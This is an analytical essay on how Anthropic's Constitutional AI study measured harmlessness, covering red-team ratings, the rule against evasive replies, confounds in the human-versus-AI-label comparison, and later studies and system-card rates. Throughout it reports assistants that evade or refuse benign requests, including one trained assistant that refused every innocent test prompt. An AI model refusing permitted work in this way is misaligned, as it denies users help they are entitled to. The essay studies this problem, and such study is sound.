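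The ratings originated in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get Anthropic's models to behave badly. After each conversation, the worker rated how successful the attempt had been, from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful"). Each rating therefore began as a worker's opinion of their own success, which isn't quite the same as how much harm a reply could do.

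The two papers describe the conversations differently. Ganguli and colleagues had workers choose the more harmful of two replies from the same model at every turn. Bai and colleagues say the conversations behind the absolute score had only one reply per turn. If workers could choose the worse of two replies, that probably made their conversations more harmful.

To score the December snapshots, the researchers picked 64 red-team prompts by hand from those they had kept out of training. Each snapshot answered every prompt 256 times, and the researchers averaged the predicted ratings of all 16,384 replies. They also scored replies generated at temperature 0, a setting at which a model always chooses the likeliest next piece of text. (The 256 replies came from temperature 1, which allows more variation.)

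By this measure, the helpful-only RLHF assistant became more harmful during training, while HH RLHF and both versions of RL-CAI became progressively less harmful. Helpful-only RLHF got worse on both measures. HH RLHF improved on this measure but got worse on the other, as we would expect if the assistant was replacing both harmful replies and good ones with refusals.

The December rule about evasion doesn't apply to the absolute score. A red-teamer who gets only "I can't answer that" has failed, and so has one who gets a careful explanation of why the request is wrong, so both might reasonably rate the attempt 0.

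Ganguli and colleagues had already seen how this could favour evasive models. The hardest models to red-team used rejection sampling, which showed workers only the two least harmful of 16 replies. After reading the conversations, the researchers thought these models tended to be harmless by being evasive.

### How far to trust the absolute score

Bai and colleagues cautioned that the absolute scores might not be well calibrated, because workers might use the scale differently. One worker might give a mildly rude reply a 4, while another might save that rating for practical help with a crime.

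Ganguli and colleagues measured how much raters agreed by having three reviewers re-rate each of 1,000 attempts, half against a prompted model and half against an RLHF model. Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.32 among the original worker and the reviewers. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, counting ratings of 3 or 4 as successes, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original worker. They called the agreement poor to fair.

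Some replies were also hard for anyone in the group to judge. A worker could ask how to build a bomb without knowing whether the instructions in the reply would work. The researchers didn't know which workers had the relevant expertise, so a convincing but useless recipe might have received the same rating as a dangerous one.

The averages are also hard to interpret. The original ratings clustered at 0 and 4, with more at 0. Bai and colleagues trained the predictor to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the worker's rating, so the best prediction is the average rating a conversation of that kind would receive. A predicted score of 1 could therefore mean that everyone would find the conversation slightly harmful, or that it had a one-in-four chance of a 4 and would otherwise get a 0.

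These weaknesses matter less for the trend within one training run. The same predictor scored every snapshot on the same 64 prompts, so scores that were uniformly too harsh or too lenient wouldn't by themselves make HH RLHF appear to improve. Comparisons between methods are less reliable, because the predictor might misjudge a particular style of reply. The red-teaming study included no RL-CAI models, and about 46% of its attempts targeted a single prompted model with 52 billion parameters.

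Averaging 256 replies per prompt removes much of the random variation in a model's output, but 64 hand-picked prompts still can't represent every attack. The crowdworkers in the Elo tests could also change tactics after each reply. HH RLHF might have improved on the fixed prompts while becoming easier to exploit in a live conversation, which would also explain its falling Elo. Increasing evasiveness still seems more likely, because the model's training labels favoured evasive answers. Bai and colleagues published examples of evasive answers, but didn't report how often they occurred at each stage of training.

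### The same disagreement in 2023

Kundu and colleagues found a similar disagreement when they compared an RL-CAI assistant with their two assistants trained on good-for-humanity labels, one with human helpfulness data and one without.

Crowdworkers judged the assistant trained without helpfulness data to be as harmless as RL-CAI after 250 training steps. Its harmlessness Elo later declined. Kundu and colleagues attributed the decline to its loss of helpfulness, because they had told the crowdworkers to mark down evasive replies when both replies were harmless.

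The absolute harmfulness score ranked the three assistants in the opposite order.

| Assistant | Harmlessness Elo late in training | Absolute harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| RL-CAI | Highest | Most harmful |
| Good-for-humanity labels with human helpfulness data | Nearly as high as RL-CAI | In between |
| Good-for-humanity labels alone | Lowest | Least harmful |

Kundu and colleagues concluded that the two measures "capture distinct notions of harmfulness" and don't necessarily rise and fall together. This makes the December pattern less likely to be an accident of one model or one group of raters. But the two studies shared a research team, a rating rule and a way of predicting absolute harm, so they aren't fully independent.

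The printed replies also show why evasiveness is hard to define. When someone asked how to protect something essential to their survival, the assistant without helpfulness data said it wasn't designed to advise on complex ethical or strategic questions, recommended trusted human experts, and offered to help with another topic. This reply is longer and more polite than "I won't respond" and gives a reason, but it hardly engages with the question. Raters could easily disagree about whether to mark it down.

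### The objections to each rule

Without a penalty for evasion, a useless model can get an excellent harmlessness score. Bai and colleagues imagined an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" and so would never help anyone commit a crime. Researchers who relied on this score could mistake more frequent refusals for better judgement about sensitive topics.

The old rule has the advantage that the harmlessness score measures roughly what its name suggests. For a developer who wants to know how often an assistant gives dangerous instructions, even an unhelpful refusal is a success. A separate test can show whether the assistant refuses too often.

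The December rule mixes part of helpfulness into the harmlessness score. Bai and colleagues called evasive responses "completely harmless" and objected to them because they reduced transparency and helpfulness. They also acknowledged that evasiveness could be a virtue in some contexts. A fall in the December score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a model has become more dangerous, and someone using this score to choose the safest model could choose the wrong one.

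Favoring the less evasive reply when two are equally harmless especially affects comparisons between HH RLHF and RL-CAI. After comparing sample replies, Bai and colleagues described the chain-of-thought version of RL-CAI as "similarly harmless but significantly less evasive" than HH RLHF. If the same is true of the conversations in the comparison tests, much of that version's lead in harmlessness Elo could come from the rule about ties. This possibility complicates any claim that it dominates HH RLHF.

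One defence of the December rule is that the helpfulness Elo comes mostly from ordinary requests, so it would miss many refusals to discuss race, religion or crime. When someone asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, HH RLHF replied only that it couldn't respond to this content, while RL-CAI discussed racial bias in policing and sentencing.

Evasion can itself also be harmful. The April assistant claimed not to understand a question from someone who no longer wanted to live. It gave no dangerous advice, but it also failed to direct them to help. Bai and colleagues defined harmfulness to include harm to the user, so a rater could have marked down such a reply as harmful even without the new rule.

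### Why the developers wanted explained refusals

Bai and colleagues considered it important for safety that a model explain its refusals, because people should be able to see how it reaches its decisions. An explanation can show that the assistant has misunderstood an innocent question, and the person can then correct the misunderstanding, which is much harder to do after a flat refusal.

They also had a practical reason. They hoped to train models much more intensively against harm using automated red-teaming, in which a program generates the attacks. If evasive answers scored highest, more of this training would probably produce an assistant that simply refused to help. They hoped that making harmlessness more compatible with helpfulness would let them train harder for harmlessness without losing helpfulness.

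Changing the instructions made sense given these aims, because ratings based only on harm couldn't have shown whether the researchers had achieved the behaviour they wanted.

But a reply that includes an explanation isn't always good. When someone asked whether Asians can be trusted, RL-CAI's reply described the question as offensive and encouraged the user to learn about racism "so that you can become an equal opportunity employer", although the user hadn't mentioned hiring. It also suggested therapy if the user struggled with these issues. HH RLHF's reply was an apology and a refusal. A rater following the December rule would probably choose the RL-CAI reply because it engages with the question and gives an explanation, even though much of the advice is misplaced. The rule could therefore favour longer replies even when the extra text doesn't help.

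The researchers could have avoided much of the ambiguity by asking raters separately which reply in each pair was more harmful and which was more evasive. Fitting a separate score to each set of answers would have shown whether HH RLHF was becoming more harmful, more evasive or both. Readers could then have decided how much evasiveness to accept in exchange for a lower risk of harm.

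## Does the plot show that AI feedback beat human feedback?

The chart caption's claim for the December result is "less harmful at a given level of helpfulness". The stronger claim in Anthropic's policy memo is "both more helpful and more harmless than standard RLHF". Bai and colleagues made a third claim in their list of contributions, writing that training with AI labels gave results "equaling or exceeding the performance when using human feedback to evaluate harmlessness".

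Of the three claims, only the one in the contributions list attributes the result to the source of the harm labels. A reader can accept the caption's claim and still doubt the other two.

The paper's introduction makes the narrower claim that crowdworkers preferred RL-CAI to assistants trained with human labels for harm that Anthropic had "previously collected." This could be true even if AI labels don't beat human labels in general.

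### How well the charts support each claim

The caption describes the chart fairly wherever the runs overlap in helpfulness. But only RL-CAI's lead over HH RLHF bears on whether AI labels beat human ones, and the December rule against evasion probably widened that lead. RL-CAI's lead over helpful-only RLHF shows that AI harm labels work better than no harmlessness training, and the same rule may make that lead look smaller than it is.

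Outside Anthropic, writers usually took the chart as a clear win for AI feedback. *Toward Safer, More Helpful Models*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's website, said that Constitutional AI "achieves better results" than RLHF. *Constitutional AI: RLHF On Steroids* (2023), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, called it more effective as well as cheaper. But a footnote to that post adds that RL-CAI is also less helpful at a given level of harmlessness, though on the graph the gain appears larger than the loss.

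The footnote can be consistent with a Pareto improvement, even though it appears to contradict one, because each line on the chart shows how scores change during training. Here are two invented runs, with helpfulness first in each pair of scores.

| Stage of training | RLHF run | RL-CAI run |
|---|---|---|
| Early | (−20, −10) | (0, 0) |
| Middle | (50, 10) | (40, 80) |
| Late | (90, −5) | (70, 110) |

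At a helpfulness of 50, RL-CAI has a harmlessness of 90 and RLHF has a harmlessness of 10. At a harmlessness of 10, RL-CAI is less helpful than RLHF, with a score of 5 against 50, but only because RL-CAI first passes that level when it has barely started training. A developer would continue training to a helpfulness of 70 and a harmlessness of 110. Both scores are higher than RLHF's 50 and 10.

The late RLHF snapshot is a bigger problem for the memo's claim, because no RL-CAI snapshot in the example is as helpful.

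Helpful-only RLHF probably kept the highest helpfulness score. Bai and colleagues never say that any real RL-CAI snapshot matched the most helpful snapshot of helpful-only RLHF. If one had, they would have had little reason to write that RL-CAI's harmlessness came "without a great cost" to helpfulness. However, a shortfall of less than about 35 Elo would be hard to tell from a tie.

If so, the memo's claim fails when "standard RLHF" means the helpful-only assistant. If it means HH RLHF, the claim holds only if RL-CAI is more helpful. The December paper doesn't state this in its text, so the memo's readers have to judge it from plotted points without error bars. Elsewhere in the memo, Anthropic lists "minimal impact on helpfulness" among the method's benefits, which sounds like a small loss rather than a gain.

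The memo also treats a problem with one dataset as a general weakness of RLHF when it says that crowdworkers "often reward evasive responses to unethical requests". Those crowdworkers were Anthropic's own, and their instructions gave them no reason to prefer an explanation to an evasive response.

The claim in the contributions list is harder to test, because "performance" could mean harmlessness alone or both scores together. RL-CAI did exceed HH RLHF on harmlessness Elo. But the two assistants differed in several ways besides who judged harm, although the claim's wording suggests that was the only difference.

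The paper's abstract also describes "a harmless but nonevasive AI assistant", which is an absolute description, while Elo scores only measure how one model compares with another. For example, an assistant that still gives harmful replies to 10% of red-team prompts would lead a rival that gives them to 50% by 147 Elo, if raters split ties evenly. "Less harmful and less evasive than our earlier assistants" would have been accurate. The wording is more careful in the introduction, which describes the assistant as "relatively harmless", and in the results section, which describes RL-CAI as "virtually never evasive".

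### What the researchers held equal

All four runs on the chart used the same improved pretrained models, reinforcement-learning prompts and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Bai and colleagues wrote that they used the same prompts "for the purpose of doing controlled tests". The same pool of raters also judged every snapshot under the same instructions.

Both methods used the same hyperparameters, which the researchers had developed for RLHF in the April study, so these settings may have favoured the human-feedback runs.

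The shared prompts could instead have put HH RLHF at a disadvantage. In April, the researchers had partly remedied evasiveness by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts, but they couldn't do this for HH RLHF here without giving up the control. A different mixture of prompts might have produced a less evasive HH assistant from the same labels.

### What differed besides the source of the labels

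The table lists the main differences between HH RLHF and RL-CAI.

| | HH RLHF | RL-CAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged harm in the training data | Mostly workers from MTurk and Upwork | A language model |
| Their instructions | Pick the more harmful reply, which then counts as the worse one | Pick the better reply under one of 16 written principles |
| Replies they compared | Replies from earlier assistants | Replies from SL-CAI |
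| Number of harm labels | About 44,000 in the April data | 182,831 |
| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Pretrained model | SL-CAI |

HH RLHF's training labels didn't match the December rule on evasion, which favours RL-CAI in the comparison. If the two assistants were equally harmless but HH RLHF evaded a third of the red-team prompts, the rule alone could give RL-CAI a 120-point Elo lead.

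In the caption, Bai and colleagues used the rule only to explain why the two RLHF assistants had such similar harmlessness scores. They didn't mention that the rule could also have widened RL-CAI's lead over HH RLHF.

The feedback model wasn't given the raters' rule either, since none of the 16 principles mentions evasiveness. But three of them are about choosing a reply that is helpful as well as harmless, and two are about choosing the reply that answers the person in a more friendly or thoughtful way. These are closer to what the December raters wanted than the instruction "pick the more harmful reply" was.

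RL-CAI started from SL-CAI, which gave it a head start on harmlessness. Bai and colleagues intended this partly to shorten the later training. They had some reason to think that a head start fades, since they had stopped using context distillation for the RLHF runs after finding that reinforcement learning improved the models much more. But SL-CAI's supervised training was extensive, so its advantage could have lasted longer.

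The supervised stage may also explain much of RL-CAI's openness. The revised replies were rarely evasive, so SL-CAI, which was trained to imitate them, probably gave few evasive replies for the feedback model to judge. An assistant trained from SL-CAI on the old human harm labels might also have been fairly open, although those labels could have made it refuse more often.

RL-CAI's preference model was trained on about four times as many harm labels as the April study collected. In April, Bai and colleagues found that a preference model's accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the data doubled. Four times the data is two doublings, so the extra labels probably helped RL-CAI.

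The true ratio may be smaller. The December paper doesn't give the number of human harm labels behind HH RLHF, but it mentions preference models trained on "several hundred thousand" human labels. The three April batches total only 162,000, so Anthropic had probably collected more by December.

The number of harm labels also affects the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. About 57% of the comparisons used for RL-CAI concerned harm. If HH RLHF's preference model combined 44,000 harm comparisons with the same 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, about 25% of its comparisons concerned harm. A larger share could make an assistant more harmless but less helpful, even if the method were no better. Bai and colleagues present the AI labels as a way to reduce human work and don't discuss whether the number of labels affected the result.

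SL-CAI generated both replies in every AI-labelled pair, and reinforcement learning started from the same model. RL-CAI's preference model was therefore trained on replies much like those it would soon score. Bai and colleagues suspected that this similarity improved the results. HH RLHF's preference model, by contrast, learned about harm mostly from an older model's replies and then scored replies from a new one.

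An experiment from the April study shows that this can matter even when people supply all the labels. Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter assistants for helpfulness with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One assistant's data compared only replies from the project's starting model, while the other's was an even mixture of comparisons from that model, rejection sampling and later RLHF assistants. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture.

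The researchers rewrote some principles after seeing RL-CAI models overreact, and three of the final 16 warn against replies that are preachy, accusatory or condescending. Anthropic later wrote that the models had sometimes become "judgmental or annoying", and rightly presented the easy fix as a strength of the method. But the fix also gave RL-CAI a round of corrections that the human harm labels didn't get. This probably made RL-CAI's replies more appealing to raters, by an unknown amount.

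The December tests switched to Surge AI workers as raters, so HH RLHF lost the advantage of being graded by the people who had trained it. If the two groups had different ideas about harm, this would have lowered its harmlessness score. The switch didn't favour RL-CAI directly, because the same workers judged every assistant.

The change probably affected the comparison of helpfulness scores less, because all the assistants had learned helpfulness from human labels. Bai and colleagues mention the new supplier only when discussing why some results differ from April's. Removing the old advantage arguably made the test fairer, but the test doesn't show how RL-CAI would have compared with an assistant trained on the Surge AI workers' own choices.

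Some conditions favoured HH RLHF. For example, the feedback model probably had weaker judgement, and the hyperparameters were inherited from RLHF. But most of the differences favoured RL-CAI, and nobody has measured the size of their effects. The chart therefore can't show that AI labels were better than human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) likewise says that the December study "did not directly compare the efficacy of human vs. AI feedback".

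### The case for comparing whole methods

The researchers could reply that they did not set out to measure label quality. Their stated aims were to use AI to help supervise AI, to get rid of evasive replies, to make the training goals easier to read, and to change those goals without collecting new human labels. They also wrote that they could have mixed human and AI labels for harm, but used only AI labels to demonstrate the technique.

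On this view, the supervised stage, the extra labels and the rewritten principles are all parts of the method, and the chart should include their effects. Even the mismatch in instructions supports the method. When Anthropic decided that evasive answers were a problem, its old human labels were out of date. Replacing them would have meant paying people to provoke and read thousands more harmful replies. With AI feedback, the researchers could rewrite a few sentences of the principles and have a language model label a new set. In the policy memo, Anthropic emphasises the time saved and workers' reduced exposure to offensive material.

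The method also produced the behaviour Anthropic wanted, since RL-CAI usually discussed sensitive questions that HH RLHF refused to answer. Anthropic later trained its commercial assistant, Claude, with Constitutional AI.

This is a good defence of the method and of the caption's claim. It doesn't support the statement that AI labels equalled or exceeded human ones, because that statement is about the labels, which are only one part of the method. RL-CAI also replaced human labels only for harm, and still depended on human feedback for helpfulness.

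Collecting human choices under the new instructions was also feasible. The researchers collected 8,135 harmlessness comparisons that way for their tests, nearly a fifth of the number of harm labels in the April data.

### An experiment that would isolate the labels

Researchers could test whether the source of the labels matters by training four assistants, one for each combination of human or AI labels with the old or new instructions. The old instructions would ask only which reply is less harmful. The new ones would add the rule about preferring the less evasive of two similarly harmless replies. Human labelers and the feedback model would see the same wording.

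The rest of the procedure would be the same for all four assistants:

1. SL-CAI writes two replies to each of, say, 44,000 red-team prompts.
2. Crowdworkers and the feedback model each label all of these pairs twice, once under each set of instructions.
3. The researchers train four preference models, adding the same human helpfulness comparisons to each set of harm labels.
4. They train four assistants from SL-CAI with the same prompts and settings.
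5. New raters compare the assistants, and say separately which reply is more harmful and which is more evasive.

Using fixed pairs would prevent a red-teamer's choices from steering the conversation towards worse replies. The labels would also need the same form, since the feedback model gives probabilities and a worker makes a single choice. The researchers could round the probabilities to 0 or 1, or ask several workers about each pair and use the proportion who chose each reply. Different workers should label the pairs under the two sets of instructions, so that seeing one set doesn't influence anyone's answers under the other.

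Suppose the assistants got these invented harmlessness scores from raters who followed the new instructions.

| Source of harm labels | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 80 |
| AI | 10 | 100 |

The December comparison most closely resembles a comparison of AI labels made under the new instructions with human labels made under the old ones, although the real principles never mentioned evasion. In this example, that gap is 100 points. Giving people the new instructions would account for 80 of them, and switching from people to a language model would account for only 20. If the human labels made under the new instructions had scored 20 instead, the switch to AI labels would account for 80 points, and Anthropic's claim about the labels would look much stronger.

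Detecting a 20-point Elo difference between two assistants would take about 1,200 direct comparisons, even if every choice were independent. The human labelling would cost more because it would require 88,000 choices. Repeating the experiment starting from a pretrained model would show how much the supervised stage contributes, but would double the number of training runs to eight.

A smaller version with two assistants, both using the new instructions, would still answer the main question. The April experiment on helpfulness data was about that size, with two large assistants trained on equal amounts of data.

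Lee and colleagues later carried out part of this design at Google. They took existing pairs of replies, including Anthropic's April comparisons, and trained one preference model on the original human labels and another on a language model's labels for the same pairs. They then used each preference model to train an assistant, starting both from the same supervised model. This removes the differences in starting point, replies and number of labels. But the human harm labels still came from workers who had picked the more harmful reply, so the design can't show how well people would have done under the new instructions.

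## What later comparisons of human and AI feedback found

Anthropic later ran its comparison test on two assistants that differed only in their constitutions. One used the constitution that Anthropic had published for Claude, and the other used principles that 1,002 American adults had suggested and voted on. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained both by the December method, with the same pretraining data, human helpfulness data, prompts, settings and random seeds.

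Raters from Surge AI chatted with two models at a time and made 500 comparisons for each pair. A third model, Anthropic's commercial assistant Claude Instant 1.2, served as the zero point for both scales.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution | Gap | Win rate implied by the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness Elo | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 | 2 | 50.3% |
| Harmlessness Elo | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 | 22 | 53.2% |

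(The paper's own table labels the second row "Harmfulness", but its text treats a higher score as better.)

These differences are very small. In 500 comparisons, a lead of 2 Elo means about 251 wins to 249, and a lead of 22 means about 266 to 234. The paper calls the harmlessness gap "only just statistically significant", and even that may overstate the evidence. With 500 independent choices, the standard error of a gap is about 16 Elo. The two assistants' results against Claude Instant add some indirect evidence, which lowers the standard error to about 13. A gap of 22 is then 1.7 standard errors, slightly below the usual threshold of two.

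The two assistants had nearly the same Elo scores but treated sensitive questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the one with the public constitution explained why scientists think it was real, and the other refused to answer. The public version also showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

A language model labelled harm for both assistants, so the study doesn't test whether AI labels are better than human ones. It shows how closely researchers can match two training runs to isolate one cause.

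### Changing only who labels the replies

The Google experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closer to testing the labels themselves, because it trained matched assistants on human and AI labels. The assistants were small PaLM 2 models, and a much larger PaLM 2 model supplied the AI labels. People then judged the assistants' outputs.

| Assistant | Preferred to the starting model for helpfulness | Replies rated harmless |
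|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 64% |
| Trained on human labels | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on AI labels | 63% | 88% |

Raters comparing the two assistants for helpfulness chose the one trained on AI labels 52% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from an even split. That assistant gave harmful replies significantly less often, 12% of the time compared with 24% for the assistant trained on human labels. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the length of the replies.

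For harmlessness, the raters labeled each reply separately as harmless or harmful, because many replies were equally safe and hard to rank. If raters had compared replies in pairs and split ties evenly, harmless rates of 88% for the AI-label assistant and 76% for the human-label assistant would give the AI-label assistant 56% of the wins and a 42-point Elo lead.

Because the assistants were matched, this comparison is better evidence about the labels than the December chart. It supports the claim that AI labels can be as good as or better than human ones, at least for harm and with these human labels.

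But evasive answers could account for some of the gain. Raters who are asked only whether a reply is harmful have no reason to mark down an evasive one. The labelling prompt also contained an instruction to choose the more harmful reply, much like Anthropic's instruction to its red-teamers, and two worked examples. In one, a user asks how to embezzle money, and an explanation is marked as the harmful reply. The better reply is therefore "I'm afraid that's not how it works, can you explain more?" A labeller that follows this example will favour confused or evasive replies over harmful ones, and may never learn to prefer a thoughtful refusal.

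Lee and colleagues also trained separate assistants for helpfulness and harmlessness, and scored each only on its own task. An assistant that refused everything would have had a perfect harmless rate, and the results would not have shown how unhelpful it was. The experiment therefore can't establish which method is less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, which is the comparison made in the December caption.

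The size of the labeller may matter too. In a separate test on summaries of Reddit posts, the large labeller matched human choices 78% of the time, and a labeller as small as the assistants matched them 63% of the time. People still preferred the assistant trained with the small labeller to its starting model in 68% of comparisons, compared with 71% for the large labeller. The researchers didn't repeat this test for harm.

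The preference model trained on AI labels predicted held-out human choices about harm slightly less accurately than the one trained on human labels (69.7% against 72.1%), yet it produced the more harmless assistant. Lee and colleagues concluded that this kind of accuracy is an imperfect guide to how useful a preference model will be. The human labels may also partly explain the result, because they came from Anthropic's April dataset, where Chehbouni and colleagues found that many of the preferred replies were harmful. A model that sometimes disagrees with those labels may therefore not be worse.

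### Better instructions for the human labellers

The December comparison was also unfair to human feedback because the old instructions gave workers no reason to prefer an explanation to a refusal. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) compared AI feedback with feedback from human labellers who had much more guidance. These labellers had worked with the company's safety policies for months. They generated four replies to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7 under detailed guidelines, which covered both when to refuse and how to word a refusal.

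For the AI version, the researchers turned the policies into short statements that a language model could check, such as whether a reply contains an apology or judges the user. They then added the results to the score from a preference model trained only on helpfulness:

R_total = R_helpful + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ

Here φᵢ is usually the probability that statement i is true of the reply, and wᵢ is its weight. The researchers fitted the weights so that ideal replies scored above flawed ones, and flawed ones above unsafe ones. People labelled only 518 replies for this method, and these labels helped tune the checking prompts.

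Members of the research team then judged the finished assistants without knowing which was which.

| Assistant | Replies without unsafe content | Innocent requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness training only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels added | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| AI-checked rules added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The human-label assistant was safer, but the AI-rule assistant refused far fewer innocent requests. The paper combines the rate of safe responses (a) and the rate of innocent requests not refused (b) into an F1 score, 2ab / (a + b). The AI-rule assistant had a higher F1 score than the human-label assistant, but so did the assistant with no safety training.

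That ranking depends on the prompts. On 790 unsafe prompts from real chat logs, an automated check found unsafe content in 31% of the helpful-only assistant's replies, 4% of the AI-rule assistant's and 0.2% of the human-label assistant's. F1 also gives equal weight to refusing a safe request and answering a dangerous one, and a developer could reasonably weight them differently.

The failed first attempt with human labels is more informative about the 2022 dispute than the final scores are. The first assistant trained on those labels refused every innocent prompt in the test set and got a "perfect" safety score. Mu and colleagues traced this to the comparisons, which had too few cases where a refusal of a safe request ranked low. After they fixed the data, again using labels from people, the assistant refused about 16% of such prompts. In April 2022, Bai and colleagues suspected that their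 data had exaggerated the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Mu and colleagues' result is fairly direct evidence that data can do so on a large scale, even with careful labellers.

Even so, the experiment varied more than the labeller. The AI judgements went directly into the reward during reinforcement learning, whereas the human ratings were first used to train a preference model. The two assistants had also been trained to imitate different sample replies beforehand.

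OpenAI also judged replies by a different standard. For the most serious requests, its policy called for a short apology and a statement that the assistant couldn't help, with no criticism of the user. Anthropic's December raters would have marked that down as evasive if the other reply was equally harmless. OpenAI's graders would probably have objected to some RL-CAI replies as judgemental. So AI feedback that wins in one study might not win by the other's standard.

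### Studies with no human labels to compare

Two other studies resemble tests of the 2022 claim but did not test it. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) compared AI feedback with supervised training, in which a model imitates good replies. They used several open models, including Llama and Mistral, and ordinary instructions that people had given to ChatGPT.

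The study started with a common recipe in which a model first imitates replies from GPT-3.5 and then learns from the choices between replies made by GPT-4, a stronger model. The second step usually helped a lot, often raising the win rate by more than ten percentage points. But imitating GPT-4's replies, with no feedback step, worked as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the replies and the choices, the feedback step added little. Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback had come from using a weaker model's replies in the first step.

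The study used no human labels and did not measure harm, and the same model gave the feedback and judged the results, so it neither supports nor refutes Anthropic's claim. It does give a reason to test the supervised stage separately, since RL-CAI had an extensive one. In the December study, reinforcement learning improved harmlessness beyond SL-CAI, so the result for ordinary instructions may not apply to harmlessness. Sharma and colleagues also warned against extending their findings to human feedback.

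In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) tried Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B, an open model with about a sixth as many parameters as Anthropic's. Zhang had the model revise its own replies to red-team prompts from Anthropic's dataset, then trained it on about 10,000 of the revisions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then chose between new replies in about 5,000 pairs. Zhang trained the model on these choices using direct preference optimisation, which doesn't require a separate preference model.

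| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on a red-teaming test | 71% | 42% |
| MT-bench score, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-bench score, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-bench score, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

The assistant became less harmful but also less helpful. Zhang treats this loss of helpfulness as the usual result of making an assistant less harmful, and says the original study found it too. Anthropic described the original result more favorably, as a "Pareto improvement".

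Repetition probably caused some of the loss. The trained model sometimes kept repeating its polite closing lines, which Zhang traced to repeated emojis in the revisions. This would lower the score even if the assistant never refused anything. Most of the loss was in the second turn, where the model also has to continue from its own first reply.

Zhang's feedback data also came entirely from red-team prompts, so the replication left out the human helpfulness comparisons used in RL-CAI. Those comparisons seem to matter for the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, since Kundu and colleagues' assistant became less helpful without them.

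This is modest evidence that the method can reduce harm in a small open model. The study didn't train an assistant on human labels, so it can't show how they would have done. Results from one model of one size also can't support Zhang's broader suggestion that self-improvement only emerges in larger models.

### What researchers asked next

More recent work focuses less on whether AI labels are better in general and more on how to get good ones. How the model is asked can make a large difference. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) compared two kinds of AI label with human choices on about 1,000 pairs of replies for each task. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, agreed with people about harmlessness 60% of the time when it chose directly between two replies, and 82% of the time when it scored each reply separately and the researchers compared the scores.

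In 2022, Anthropic's feedback model chose between two responses. Scoring responses instead would not necessarily have produced a better RL-CAI, because agreement with human labels is only useful if the labels are good. But "AI feedback" covers methods of quite different quality, so a result for one may not hold for another.

Other researchers combine human and AI feedback. In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model labels the whole dataset, people relabel selected pairs, and the researchers retrain the preference model in several rounds. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers now use AI feedback not only to replace human choices but also to evaluate models and to grade replies against written criteria during training. This grading is close to what OpenAI did with its rules.

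The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) states that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue. It cites the Google result from Lee and colleagues, so it is not independent evidence.

### Separate rates in place of one harmlessness score

Anthropic now reports two separate rates in the system cards it publishes about new models. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests that a model handles safely, and the over-refusal rate is the share of benign requests that it refuses.

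Separate rates make rare failures easier to see. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) reports a harmless response rate of 98.76%, up from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4, so unsafe replies fell by more than half, from 2.7% to 1.2%. In a comparison test where raters split ties evenly, the same improvement would give the newer model 50.7% of the wins and a lead of only 5 Elo. That lead would reach two standard errors only after about 18,000 independent comparisons. Leaving out ties would put the same two models about 140 Elo apart.

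The rates can also move in opposite directions. *Section 8* of an unofficial online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview compares that model with Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Harmless response rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 0.71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 0.06% |

Neither model is better on every measure. According to the summary, almost all of the safety gap came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time. Developers can act on that information, whereas a harmlessness Elo score like the December one would have combined the extra failures with any credit the model got for being less evasive.

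In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on a set of cyber-related coding tests, but also refused more benign ones. A month later, it reported that Claude Opus 5 had kept a high harmless response rate and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of its recent models. Reporting both rates lets readers see whether a model that handles harmful requests well also refuses too many benign ones.

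OpenAI has tried to reduce the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness by changing how its models are trained to respond. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training a model to help as much as it safely can, instead of first deciding whether to accept or refuse the request. The reward penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and credits indirect help, such as a safer alternative. The paper reports that GPT-5, trained this way, was safer than the earlier model o3 on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and substantially more helpful. GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, but the paper also reports controlled experiments that favoured the new training. Because the paper compares two standards for a good reply, it isn't evidence about how human and AI labels compare.

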